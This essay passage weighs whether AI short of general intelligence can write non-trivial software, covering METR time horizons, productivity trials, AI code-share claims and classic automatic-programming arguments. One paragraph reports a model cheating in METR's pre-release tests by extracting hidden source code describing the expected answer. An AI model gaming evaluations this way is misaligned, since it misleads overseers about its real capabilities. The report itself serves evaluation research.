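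Confidence intervals on the previous suite had already become very wide. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses, and that the best models were close to solving everything in it. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

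A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on the horizon. A critical post, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range that determined it and pointed out that a lab could train on similar tasks.

Cheating is another source of uncertainty. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

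Two analyses by outside statisticians suggest how far to trust METR's time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is therefore an uneven measure of difficulty, though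 less so for programs that take hours or days, where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can score most of them. The people METR times are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

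The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

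Figures from inside the companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from an index of general capability, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

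Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This is compatible with the 16-minute figure if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, since a system could then complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail a fifth of 15-minute ones. The same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

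These results are a good reason not to read "a week" as a week of a programmer's job, but they matter less to whether a program is non-trivial. A program that takes a skilled person a week to write is a week's work, even if somebody else wrote a very clear specification for it. The clear specification affects how much credit the machine deserves, and that depends on what counts as working without human programmers.

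### Three programs scored

The measures conflict most when the programs are very different. The table compares three programs. The first is a seventeen-instruction routine for sorting three numbers, which Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system found and which now runs inside millions of programs. The second is a booking form like the dentist's. The third is a C compiler that can build an operating system, like the compiler a team of coding agents wrote in 2026. Most of the table's entries are rough estimates.

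| Measure | Sorting routine | Booking form | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17 | a few thousand | about 100,000 |
| Information beyond the specification | almost none, if search is free | moderate, much of it arbitrary | large |
| Human time | minutes for an ordinary version; no known time for this one | about a week | years |
| Novelty | one instruction shorter than the previous best | very low | low, since many exist |
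| Use by others | enormous | one practice and its patients | from nobody to millions |
| Maintainability | hardly matters | essential | essential if people rely on it |

The compiler ranks first by lines of code and the sorting routine last, but the sorting routine ranks first by use and novelty. The human time needed for the routine is especially hard to estimate, because students write ordinary versions as an exercise, yet experts had worked on such routines for decades without publishing this one. Human time can't be measured at all for a program that no person has managed to write.

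### A graded standard

No single threshold covers all of this, so it is better to use grades, and the best basis for them is the time a person would need to write the software. That person is a skilled programmer who is new to the project and has the same specification, libraries and tests as the machine. Code that could be produced mechanically, such as the million translated lines, counts only as the time needed to write a program that would generate it.

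| Grade | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under an hour | a script that renames photographs by date |
| 1 | an hour to a working day | a tool that merges two customer lists and reports conflicts |
| 2 | a day to a month | the booking form |
| 3 | a month to a year | a compiler for a small teaching language |
| 4 | over a year | the C compiler |

Anyone making a claim about a system should then state the grade and the success rate, and say whether the programs were checked by automatic tests, by a programmer who read the code, or by people who relied on them. They should also mention any published programs that already do the same job. The sorting routine gets no grade, so anyone citing it as evidence has to argue from its novelty or its use.

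By this standard, GPT-5 wrote grade 1 programs at 50% success and grade 0 programs at 80%. GPT-6 Astra reaches grade 2 at 50%, on clean tasks. Coarse grades suit the evidence because a twofold error often leaves the grade unchanged. Even these grades are too fine for Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers parts of grades 1 and 2.

Grading programs splits the negative thesis into five claims, one for each grade. Let N(g) be the claim that no system weaker than general intelligence can write programs of grade g or higher without human programmers. If N(2) is true, then so are N(3) and N(4), so the claim is easier to defend at higher grades. N(0) is false, because even a tool that works out spreadsheet formulas from examples writes programs that would take a person a few minutes. The remaining question is at which grade, if any, the claim becomes true.

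Someone who doesn't state which grade they mean can change it while using the same words. A sceptic who would have been impressed by grade 1 in 2020 can dismiss a booking form as boilerplate, then dismiss a compiler because compilers are in every textbook. The first objection is about size and the second is about novelty, and the sceptic may never have said which one mattered. Whether such a shift is unfair depends on who has the burden of proof. An enthusiast can make the opposite shift by showing that a weak system writes grade 1 scripts and then concluding that AI research will soon be automated, which would presumably take grade 3 or 4 programs.

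## What counts as working without human programmers

People contribute to every program an AI system writes. Someone wants the program and describes it, and others may have written the tests, built the harness or published the code the model trained on. Whether the system worked without human programmers depends on which of these contributions count as programming.

### What people contribute

One way to sort these contributions is to ask whether someone who knows the subject but cannot program, like the dentist in the earlier example, could have made them.

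The dentist can supply the goal. Human programmers also get their goals from other people, so needing a goal from outside doesn't disqualify a machine.

Specifications are harder to classify because they come in every degree of detail. The dentist can explain that a colleague takes no new patients on Fridays, but probably can't decide how the program should store bookings or what it should do if the connection drops halfway through one. Even tiny specifications can have gaps. Meyer's *Questions and answers on AI and verification* gives an example from a listener at a talk, a program to find the eighth term of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The answer is 13 if the sequence starts with 0 and 1, but 21 if it starts with 1 and 1.

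Tests are similar. The dentist could say that if two patients ask for ten o'clock on Tuesday, only one may get it. But a programmer is usually needed to turn that rule into an automated test suite that also covers cases the dentist would never think of. Another of Meyer's listeners said that most people who have never released software have no idea what needs checking. A good test oracle can be the product of years of programmers' work, and the agents that wrote a C compiler in 2026 had this kind of help.

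It seems fair to treat a general-purpose harness and the training data as part of the system, even though programmers wrote the harness and the training data contains code by many programmers. They usually did this work before anyone asked for a booking form, and human programmers get similar help from editors, textbooks and other people's code. That changes if somebody builds a harness for one particular program and divides the work among the agents, because the harness then contains some of that program's design. If a model reproduces a published program almost word for word, the people who published it did the programming.

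Whether a system works without human programmers also depends on the corrections people give it along the way. Any receptionist could complain that "two patients turned up at ten", but "lock the slot before you save the booking" is a diagnosis with a remedy. A system that needs a hundred corrections of the second kind has a human programmer, even if that person never types a line of code.

A reviewer who only accepts or rejects finished work can still improve the results a lot by selecting among attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 20% and ten attempts, that is 89%. Someone who can recognise the good attempt by reading the code can therefore get fairly reliable results from a model that usually fails. The real gain is smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same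 tasks. The dentist can also reject attempts, but only for faults that show up in use.

All this suggests that a system writes a program without human programmers if someone unable to program could have done everything people did for that particular program. Any judgment of generality must apply to this same system, including its general-purpose tools. The standard is imprecise, because a client who has spent weeks explaining exceptions to an agent may have learned some programming along the way.

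### The compiler as a test case

A compiler needs no corrections, and hardly anyone reviews its output. People have delegated low-level code to machines for decades, as es617 (2026) puts it on a personal blog. Yet compilers haven't replaced programmers, because the description a compiler needs is itself a program, which a non-programmer such as a dentist couldn't write.

Writing software without human programmers used to be called automatic programming. In 1985, when the United States was planning a missile defence system and some people hoped computers would write its software from specifications, the computer scientist David Parnas concluded that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". He recalled a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn on whether automatic programming was feasible. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape, and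 Gorn's automatic system would have let them write a short code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes. The term was later used for compilers. *Automatic Programming*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, similarly defines "automatic" as having meant "more automatic than current practice".

Parnas didn't think specifications would remove the need for human programmers. If a specification describes an algorithm (a step-by-step method), writing it is programming. If it doesn't, he wrote, the resulting program is usually woefully inefficient.

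Much the same argument took place on an online forum around 2012, when a member was interviewing AI researchers by email. One of them, William Uther, said that automatic programming was a whole field and that its main difficulties had been in specifying what you wanted. After that, computers were quite effective at producing the program, though Uther wasn't sure whether anyone had tried to make them design complex algorithms. A reader replied that tools for turning a description into code already exist and are "called compilers", and that if your description is unambiguous, you have already written your program. Many members upvoted the reply. Another member was annoyed by it, because Uther obviously knew what a compiler was and the goal was a tool that did more of the programmer's work, but the first reader explained that the comment was meant as a joke.

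The joke goes too far as an argument, because a description can be unambiguous without being a program. Forum members used sorting as an example. To sort a list A is to produce a list f(A) that contains exactly the same items and in which f(A)[n] ≤ f(A)[n+1] for every n. (Without the first condition, a program that always returned zeros would pass.) Any output either meets this description or doesn't, but the description gives no method for producing one that does. One member pointed out that a program could shuffle the items at random until they were in order. For twenty different numbers, that takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, or 77 years at a billion shuffles a second. Parnas was right about programs like this one. But finding a method that takes only microseconds is also programming, and whoever or whatever finds it has added something that the specification lacked.

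Other readers in the Uther discussion pointed to systems that start from less than a full description. One was Macho, which Anthony Cozzie and two colleagues presented in 2011. It was meant to turn a manual page, the short reference text for a command, into a working program. Another was programming by sketching, from a 2005 paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, in which a programmer leaves holes in a program for the computer to fill. One reader suspected that people would eventually call any useful tool of this sort a compiler.

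es617 distinguishes compilers from AI on the grounds that compilers are deterministic and formally specified, so the same input gives the same output, whereas an AI system may produce something different each time. That difference matters for how far to trust the output, but much less for who did the programming. An engineer can remove most of the variation by having software always pick the model's most probable token, but the choice of how to store the dentist's bookings would still be left to the model. Tony Hoare, who invented the quicksort algorithm, drew a more useful distinction. A compiler has a finite set of valid translations of the program it receives, but infinitely many programs may satisfy a specification. The more choices a description leaves open, the more of the programming is done by whoever or whatever makes them.

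### From autocompletion to delivery

The stages below run from the least independent machine to the most.

| Stage | What the machine does | What a programmer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | finishes the line or function that someone is typing | everything else, including accepting or rejecting each suggestion |
| Chat | writes a piece of code on request | designs the program, pastes the code in, runs it and fixes it |
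| Supervised agent | edits files and runs tests for one task | sets the task, watches, corrects and reviews |
| Delegation | completes whole tasks, sometimes as a team of agents | specifies the tasks and approves the results |
| Delivery from a specification | builds the whole program | writes a detailed specification or the tests |
| Delivery from a short request | questions the client, then builds and maintains the program | nothing |

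Assistive AI includes code completion, chat, and the part of the supervised-agent stage where an agent waits for approval before every command. An agent is no longer assistive once it edits code and runs commands without asking, and the programmer looks only at the result.

Programmers remain necessary well beyond that point. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the company's workflow as "truly agentic". According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), this means that engineers supervise autonomous digital teams instead of giving prompts for the AI to complete. This is delegation, with programmers still supervising the work. Only delivery from a short request clearly meets the standard. Delivery from a specification meets it if the client could have written the specification and tests.

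### Trials of coding assistants

The best-known experiments test tools at the assistive end of the scale. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. In May and June 2022, the team hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and asked everyone to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. They paid more for faster work, up to $160. Among the 35 in each group who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a saving of 55.8% with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

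The experimenters had already done a good part of the programming. They supplied a skeleton of the program, exact rules for its responses (such as status 404 for a missing file) and twelve tests that participants could see but not change. The remaining work was mostly coding, and a model would have seen many examples of the task in training. The trial is now mainly of historical interest.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used real work instead. The researchers, from METR, recruited 16 programmers who had on average worked for five years on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, typically taking about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could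 use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers had expected −24%. The result was +19%: they were slower when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

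Screen recordings gave some idea of why. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, including a lot that nobody had written down, which left less room for the AI to help. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say the result is compatible with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects.

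The slowdown probably didn't last. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). S was −18% for the original group, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% for the newcomers, with an interval from −15% to +9%. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers were so unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One person completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Those running several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

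Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than its second trial measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speed-ups between 5% and 25%, depending on the tasks and developers, partly with assumptions chosen to favour high values. None of these numbers covers models from late 2026.

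In May, METR (2026) surveyed people, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. METR calls surveys useful but flawed, since respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. That warning seems fair, given that the believed and measured effects differed by nearly 40 percentage points in the first trial.

### Speed-ups and shares of code

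Every one of these trials had a programmer in both groups, so none could show what happens without one. If AI made programmers ten times faster, they might still be indispensable for the remaining tenth of the work. A slowdown doesn't show that the AI is incapable, either. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without help could often implement the core of tasks from some of the same projects, though they typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the projects' style rules. This evidence is more relevant to the negative thesis than the 19% slowdown because it concerns what the AI did alone.

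Companies prefer to publish the share of their code that AI writes. In April 2026, Google (2026) reported that 75% of its new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025.

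These shares depend heavily on what people count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams, and that AI wrote more like 50% of merged lines across the company. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. "Significantly assisted" could include a function that a person wrote and an AI tidied up.

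Even an accurate figure for AI's share of code doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 report behind the 80% figure, also puts output per engineer at eight times the 2024 level. If people wrote the other 20%, each engineer would be writing 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024. AI could therefore reach an 80% share just by adding code to what people already wrote, though that probably isn't what happened, given the reports of engineers who have stopped writing code altogether. The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain behind the surge in output is unclear.

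Even if AI wrote 100% of the code, that wouldn't show that it can work without human programmers. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. But Cherny was still in charge of the product, and a count of lines of code leaves out decisions about what to build. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on the future of software engineering, argues that the innovative parts of a project, where people look for novel solutions to unfamiliar problems, are the hardest to automate.

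*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October Pichai considered the share of code written by AI no longer relevant and said that Google now tracks productivity and quality. According to Pichai's figures, reported by 龙 in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, code output rose 30% in the four weeks after Google's developers got the model Gemini 4 Argon, and rollbacks, in which engineers undo a faulty change, fell by about a third. Fewer rollbacks suggest better code, which the share doesn't measure, but these figures still describe programmers working with AI.

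None of these companies' figures gives the share of programs that people use without a programmer having specified, corrected or approved them, the share that would matter for the two theses.

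## The argument that writing software requires general intelligence

The usual argument for the negative thesis starts from the fact that clients leave most of what they want unsaid. Whoever writes the program has to supply the rest, and doing that well seems to take a mind that knows much of what people know. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Useful requests for software are incomplete.
2. Completing them takes knowledge of the world and of what people want.
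3. Software can concern any part of life, so there is no limit to what a programmer may need to know.
4. Therefore, a system that can write software on request must be generally intelligent.

In 2012, a commenter on Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky made the argument in one line. The commenter thought of tool AI as a collection of narrow programs, each good at one sort of question, plus a program to choose among them and another to select the answers. The commenter would have loved an AI that wrote these tools itself, but thought that this "requires general intelligence, because it needs to understand the questions". The fuller versions of the argument are older and come from people who built software or tried to automate building it.

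### Requests leave things out

*Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) describes a "cocktail party" idea of the field. In this idea, a user who knows only their own business writes a brief requirement, and a system that has only programming knowledge turns it into an efficient program, in any line of business and with no human help. Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who had worked on an automated assistant for programmers at MIT, first criticized this idea in a 1988 article. Aalto University's course page *Automated Software Engineering Myth* repeats the article's list of myths and applies it to language models.

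Rich and Waters illustrate an incomplete request with a cash machine. The client can easily say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount, and that the machine then pays out. This leaves out the layout of every screen, what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects its stored passwords from its own staff, and what should happen when the telephone line fails. The client presumably also wants the program to be fast, easy to modify and cheap, and can't say in advance how much of one to give up for another. Rich and Waters argue that even a contract, to which requirements are sometimes compared, only works between parties acting in good faith, because nobody can write down enough to constrain an adversary.

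Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, went further and argued that "the client does not know what he wants". Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, such as expressing a design in code, and essential ones, which lie in working out the design. He thought the hardest part was deciding what to build. In his view, even with an engineer's help, a client can't specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. Brooks also noticed that much of the complexity is arbitrary, because software has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed in different ways. Even a very clever programmer couldn't deduce, for example, that one of the dentists takes no new patients on Fridays.

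Brooks allowed for some exceptions, such as sorting and certain differential equations, where existing systems could generate a program from a statement of the problem. Otherwise, requests do seem to be incomplete, but many of the gaps are harmless. A dentist who doesn't mention the colour of a button will accept almost any colour. A careful reader can close other gaps by reasoning from the request itself. Rich and Waters describe a function that reads a piece of text and returns the value of the octal (base-8) number in it, or −1 if there isn't one. Their description leaves open whether the number can be negative. The sensible reading is that it can't, because a result of −1 would otherwise have two meanings, and working this out takes no knowledge of the world.

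The gaps that matter are those nobody can infer, and a system can fill them by asking the client, or by showing the client a version and revising it. Human programmers work this way too. Brooks recommended rapid prototyping, or building a rough version early for the client to try. Rich and Waters wanted automatic systems to explain the assumptions they had added, so that users could correct them. If a request leaves N possible programs that differ in ways the client cares about, a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number, so log₂ N well-chosen questions are enough, or about 20 for a million programs.

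It is difficult to choose the right questions. A system that doesn't know a practice might turn new patients away won't ask whether it does. A prototype helps because the receptionist can spot a wrong booking even if nobody asked the right question. It helps much less with faults that clients can't see, such as security holes, or with software that has to work the first time it is needed, like the missile defence system that worried Parnas. Feedback therefore reduces how much a system must know beforehand, sometimes by a lot, but the system still needs some prior knowledge.

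### Knowledge without the rest

To show how much knowledge writing software takes, Rich and Waters follow a company's new accounting system through four people. A manager, who may know only a little accounting, makes a vague request. An accounting expert turns this into a detailed requirement, and a systems analyst who understands both accounting and programming turns the requirement into a specification. Even the programmer who codes it needs to know some accounting, or the system is unlikely to work. The people who know no programming deal directly only with people who know some accounting. Rich and Waters conclude that a brief description works only if the listener knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker.

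Evidence for this came from the oil industry. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984) described software at Schlumberger, a company whose analysts use measurements from instruments lowered into a borehole to work out whether the rock contains oil or gas. The programs were 50 to 200 pages long. About a quarter of the code for calculations carried out the central ones, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a result implying that water filled more than 100% of the space in the rock. Barstow concluded that the programs were complex because of the knowledge they drew on, and that designing algorithms, which most researchers in automatic programming were studying, was not the hard part.

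One of his examples is a problem with seven equations and seven unknowns. A system that knew only algebra would solve the equations and produce the code. An analyst knows that two of the equations, for gamma rays and electrical resistance, are rough approximations, and so prefers to analyse the solid rock separately from the fluids. The solid part then has too few reliable equations. But the analyst also knows that silt is essentially ground-up quartz and that the two remaining instruments can't distinguish it from the surrounding quartz, so the analyst can treat the silt and quartz as one material and separate them later. An expert programmer who knew nothing about rocks would not think of this.

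So completing a request does take knowledge, but a system with that knowledge may not need the rest of general intelligence. Drexler gives the example of an ideal translator. It would know a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these, but it would only turn one text into another. He thought a system could similarly learn what people want, using news, novels, advice columns and legal texts to predict what they would approve of, without pursuing any goal in the world.

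Broad knowledge in a person is a sign that they can learn, because they had to acquire it themselves. Drexler pointed out that the same isn't true of machines, since developers can train a system and then use it without any further learning. GPT-5 is a fairly good example, because it had broad knowledge but couldn't retain anything new from one day to the next.

Defenders of the argument can reply that having knowledge is different from using it. A model may have read thousands of pages about public holidays and still write a booking system that offers appointments on Christmas Day. This is a fair point, but applying knowledge to one kind of work may not require general intelligence either. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) criticised Drexler's report on many points, but found it plausible that a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace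 them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. If so, it is at least as plausible that a system could learn to write booking software without general intelligence.

### One domain or every domain

Any particular program deals with a limited range of subjects, even though software as a whole may have no such limit. Writing an accounting system requires knowledge of accounting but not of boreholes. Barstow's group built an experimental system, φ₀, that wrote programs for testing new theories about borehole measurements. An analyst used menus and icons to describe a theory in the field's ordinary notation, and φ₀ manipulated the equations and produced the program within minutes. Analysts typically spent hours to days on such programs. Measured by human time, this suggests grade 1 or even grade 2, although a skilled programmer would presumably have been faster than an analyst.

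φ₀ never came into wide use. Barstow blamed its narrow boundaries, since it couldn't handle even such common ideas as doing steps in order or only under certain conditions. His experience is evidence that a useful programming system needs some breadth. But φ₀ wasn't generally intelligent, and within its boundaries the user didn't have to program.

Rich and Waters made the same concession. They thought nobody could yet build a system that communicated directly with end users, worked in every domain and needed no human help, and they noted that all existing approaches gave up one of these. But they considered a fully automatic program generator for end users feasible "right now" if its domain was narrow enough. So they didn't think their argument from missing knowledge ruled out automatic programming in a single domain.

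The gap between the argument and the negative thesis is easiest to see in symbols. Let P_d(x) mean "x can write non-trivial software for domain d without human programmers".

- What the argument supports: if P_d(x) for every d, then x is not weaker than general intelligence.
- What the negative thesis requires: if P_d(x) for at least one d, then x is not weaker than general intelligence.

The second statement is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first. The argument is only about a system that can write software for every domain. A system that wrote good software for accountants, or for fifty industries but not for thousands of others, would be consistent with the argument and would still refute the negative thesis that AI short of general intelligence can't write non-trivial software.

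Expertise in every domain is more than general intelligence would provide. No human programmer is an expert in everything, and Rich and Waters call such expertise superhuman. The table of myths and realities from Aalto University even includes domains that nobody has invented yet. The natural way to fix the claim is to require only that a general programmer be able to learn any domain when a job calls for it, as people can. In *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, Yellin (2023) used a related idea to argue that a language model trained on existing code can't write programs for new kinds of hardware, new programming frameworks or new problems in the world, because it has no code for them to learn from.

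That is too strong for coding agents, which can read a new framework's manual and work from it. This is a limited kind of learning, because the model doesn't change, but one project may not require more. The repaired argument also still concerns every domain. A system that could learn to write software for new industries but couldn't learn to follow a film would meet the argument's requirement only if it could also write software that follows films.

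The argument is still right that domains overlap. A booking program for a dentist, for example, has to handle public holidays, privacy law, patients who share a name, and clocks that go back an hour in autumn. A system that knows nothing of ordinary life will get some of these wrong. This is a good reason to expect successful programming systems to be broad, but a system can be broad and still fall well short of matching a median adult at most cognitive tasks.

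### AI-complete tasks

People sometimes summarize the argument by calling programming AI-complete. A task is AI-complete if any system that could do it could also do every other task that requires human-level intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-completeness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Erik Mueller's 1987 dissertation called daydreaming "one more AI-complete problem", on the view that solving any AI-complete problem would solve them all.

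Claims that a task is AI-complete usually rest on the impression that it requires every mental ability, not on a proof of the kind mathematicians use to establish NP-completeness. That impression has been unreliable. Machine translation was a standard example of an AI-complete task, but Google Translate became useful while doing little besides translating, and by 2019 Ngo cited it as a typical specialised application.

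The case that programming requires general intelligence is stronger than the case that translation does, because other tasks can be converted into programming. A system that could write every possible program could write one that follows a film, and would indirectly have every ability that software can have. This makes the 2012 comment plausible, since the AI it described was supposed to write tools for any question.

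But the conversion only works if the system can write the film-following program. A system that writes booking forms and compilers might fail at this, and then its programming ability would not enable it to follow a film. For decades, human programmers wrote operating systems and payroll software while nobody knew how to write a program that could follow a film. Writing every program may well be AI-complete, but the negative thesis is about writing some non-trivial ones.

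### Undecidability and worst cases

A separate argument comes from the mathematics of computation and applies even when the client has specified the software completely.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as sorting every list correctly. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. To prove this for sorting, suppose a checker C could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Take any program q and build a program r that runs q, ignores the result, and then sorts its input by a reliable method. r sorts correctly if q eventually stops, but never reaches the sorting if q runs forever. Checking r with C would therefore show whether q stops. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so C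 can't exist.

The theorem limits what anyone can find out about arbitrary programs. A programmer has an easier job because they can choose to write a program that is simple enough to check. If they can't tell whether a tangled program sorts correctly, they can throw it away and write a clear one.

*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion column in a computer science magazine, argues from results about how long program synthesis takes. The main result, which Richard Statman proved in 1979, is about the simply typed lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. A function's type specifies the kinds of things it takes and returns, so it acts as a simple specification. For example, the type A → (B → A) describes a function that takes an A, then a B, and returns an A. A program can satisfy it by returning its first input. No program has the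 type A → B, because the language has no way to turn an arbitrary A into a B.

Statman showed that deciding whether any program has a given type is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length. Most experts expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case, and the column puts it at about 2ⁿ steps for a specification of size n. With n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The column argues that generating correct programs from English can't be any easier, because English includes formal specifications as a special case, and concludes that language models will not end programming.

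The premises about complexity are sound, but they concern the worst case. They imply that every method will be very slow on some specifications, but not that it will be slow on the ones clients bring. Type inference in the programming language ML, where the computer works out types the programmer left out, also takes exponential time in the worst case, yet programmers use it all day without noticing a delay. Most commercial software resembles earlier software, and a programmer can adapt a known solution without searching through every possible program. Course notes from UT Austin on the 1988 article say that the explosion of combinations limits purely deductive methods to small problems, and quote the article as attributing the benefits of automatic programming almost entirely to reusing knowledge.

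A more basic problem with using these theorems against weaker AI is that human programmers face the same worst cases. Nobody can quickly find programs for arbitrary specifications of a hundred symbols, or tell in general whether a program stops. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and stop only if it finds one. Knowing whether it will stop would require settling the conjecture. If the theorems showed that weaker AI can't write software, they would show the same of people and of any AGI, so they can't establish a difference between weaker AI and AGI.

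The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human minds are not bound by the limits on algorithms, but this is a minority view. Anyone using it as a reply here would also have to show that programmers use this extra ability when they write ordinary software, such as payroll systems.

### One wrong character

An essay with a few flaws keeps its meaning, but, as Yellin writes, "A program cannot be almost right, it must be exactly right". A machine that composes plausible text from millions of examples might therefore do well at essays and badly at code.

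Suppose a program has n tokens and the machine gets each one right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others. The probability that the whole program is right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 10,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.1%, this is about 0.0045%, or one chance in 22,000. An essay of the same length with the same error rate would contain about ten odd words, which most readers would forgive.

This calculation assumes that nobody corrects the program after writing it, but people and coding agents both test and repair their programs repeatedly. A compiler rejects many wrong characters immediately, and tests reveal others. If each round of testing and repair removes half of the remaining faults, the ten expected faults fall to about 0.08 after seven rounds. Real progress is less smooth because repairs sometimes add new faults. The strictness of programs helps coding agents, because a crash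 is a clear sign that something is wrong, while a weak paragraph in an essay produces no such signal.

Yellin knew that OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode, the leading code models of the time, generated many candidate programs and filtered them with tests, discarding those that gave wrong outputs for known inputs. Yellin objected that many programs have no simple list of inputs and outputs. One example was a program that checks the software on each server and updates it if the server's configuration allows. In such cases somebody has to program the tests too, often before the project's requirements are clear. An agent can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

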